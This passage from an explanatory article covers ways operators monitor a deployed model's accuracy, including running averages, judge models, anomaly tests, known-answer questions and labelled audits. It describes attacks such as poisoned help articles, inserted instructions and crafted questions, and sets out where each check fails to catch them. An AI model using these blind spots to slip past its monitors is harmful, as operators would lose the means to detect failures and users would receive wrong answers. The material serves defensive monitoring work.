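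The monitor is also slow to detect a late attack, because it tracks the average since monitoring began. Suppose accuracy is 80% for 100 days and then falls to 72%, and the operator tolerates a drop of three percentage points. Even if the operator knew whether every answer was correct, the average wouldn't cross that limit until 60 days after the attack starts. Restarting the monitor every month would help, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

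### A different model as judge

Some operators rely on a judge model without any human labels. This catches errors that the judge doesn't share, including many that the model being checked repeats in every sample, but it tends to miss errors common to different models.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured how often judges make the same mistakes. Two classifier-like judges and three language models marked the same 5,003 items, which people had also marked. When the first classifier was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with about half the time if their errors had been independent. For the second classifier, the figure was 86.5%. More expensive models from the same companies repeated these errors. A second judge is therefore unlikely to correct the first one's most confident mistakes.

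Judges are cheap, though. Marking all nine sets of items cost about six cents with the first classifier and about $20 with the most expensive of the three language models.

Giving a judge better information may help more than spending more on it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked three judges to find claims that a source document didn't support. Each judge's score was the average of the share of unsupported claims it flagged and the share of supported claims it passed, so guessing would give 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Their scores were this close even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

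This advice doesn't help when the document is false. A judge that is given the edited help article will approve an answer that copies it, and without the article the judge can rely only on its own knowledge. To catch this kind of error, the judge needs a separate, trusted copy of the facts.

The judge's instructions can also distort its marks. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only how many of the example verdicts in the judge's prompt were "yes". Too many "yes" examples raised measured accuracy by up to 26.8 points, but too many "no" examples did not lower the judge's marks below human consensus.

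Operators can test a judge with answers whose quality they already know. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, submits three such answers for each case: the official solution, the solution to a different case, and a repetition of the facts. A judge that gives high marks to the last two is unreliable. This test would not detect a judge that fails only on answers crafted to mislead it.

### Tests for unusual inputs

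Tests for unusual inputs are applied to the question instead of the answer, and they need no labels. They can catch altered images, strings of odd words, inserted instructions and repeated copies of the same question. They miss ordinary questions that an attacker has selected because the model fails on them, and they are weak against natural rewordings and small edits to genuine documents. A detector built for one kind of attack can also miss another. For example, SpectralDefense missed attacks that only raised an image classifier's confidence.

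The model can get unusual inputs right, so these tests can't replace an accuracy estimate. They are more useful for deciding which inputs to label. If an operator labels 40 of the day's unusual inputs and finds 30 errors, the problem is clear even if such inputs make up only 2% of the traffic.

### Known-answer questions in the traffic

An operator can also mix in questions whose answers are known and check the model's replies. Zhang and colleagues use a version of this in a radio experiment. The transmitter sends one symbol that the receiver knows alongside every 32 unknown ones, and errors in the known symbols reveal that conditions have changed. This works because the known and unknown symbols travel through the same channel.

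For a language model, questions with known answers likewise reveal only failures that affect the answers to those questions. They would detect a faulty model update, a damaged system prompt or an attacker who alters every question on its way to the model. They would not detect an attacker who sends crafted questions from their own account, because the model would still answer the known questions as usual. Its accuracy on those could stay at 95% even if it answered all of the attacker's questions wrongly.

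False documents are an intermediate case, because the check can catch only those its questions cover. If an assistant searches 500 help articles and the operator's questions cover 100 of them, the check has at most a 20% chance of catching an attacker who edits one article at random. Repeating the same questions every day doesn't improve that chance, but using different questions each day to cover all 500 articles over five days would eventually reach the edited one.

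Once someone has written the questions, marking the replies takes little work. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gave a language model the correct answers and found that its marks agreed with a person's on 98 to 100% of replies, depending on the type of question. On harder legal questions, *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found 88.3% agreement. The model acting as judge passed only about 3% of the wrong answers but failed 15% of the right ones, so it underestimated accuracy by about ten points. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that such judges often ignore the supplied answer when it conflicts with the one they would otherwise give. A company with an unusual returns policy, for example, should therefore check some of the marks by hand.

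### When labels are scarce or slow

The strongest practical objection to audits is that they need labels, and operators turn to label-free estimates because labels are hard to get. Fu and colleagues make this point about medical and legal questions, where marking an answer takes professional knowledge. If a lawyer needs ten minutes per answer and charges $200 an hour, an audit of 200 answers costs about $6,700, which few operators would pay every day.

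They may not need to, because the confidence-based estimate that Fu and colleagues tested was only about as accurate, on average, as an estimate from 40 labels per task. It matched 128 labels in two of twelve settings. Labeling 40 confident answers would cost the same operator about $1,300, and in the example above it would reveal about nine errors where the model's confidence predicted two.

An operator can also spread the labeling over several days. Labeling 20 random answers a day gives 200 after ten days, enough to detect a lasting attack of the size in the main example. This would probably miss a one-day attack, because the margin of error on 20 labels is about 20 percentage points. The operator can also use judges, tests for unusual inputs and questions with known answers every day, and a warning from any of them is a reason to label more answers immediately.

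Slow labels are a harder problem than expensive ones. If a model predicts which borrowers will repay a five-year loan, nobody can label today's predictions this week, however much they spend. The operator can audit older predictions but may learn little about an attack that began yesterday. They then have to rely on assumptions about the new data, as the disagreement-discrepancy bound does, or limit how much harm a wrong answer can do before the outcome is known.
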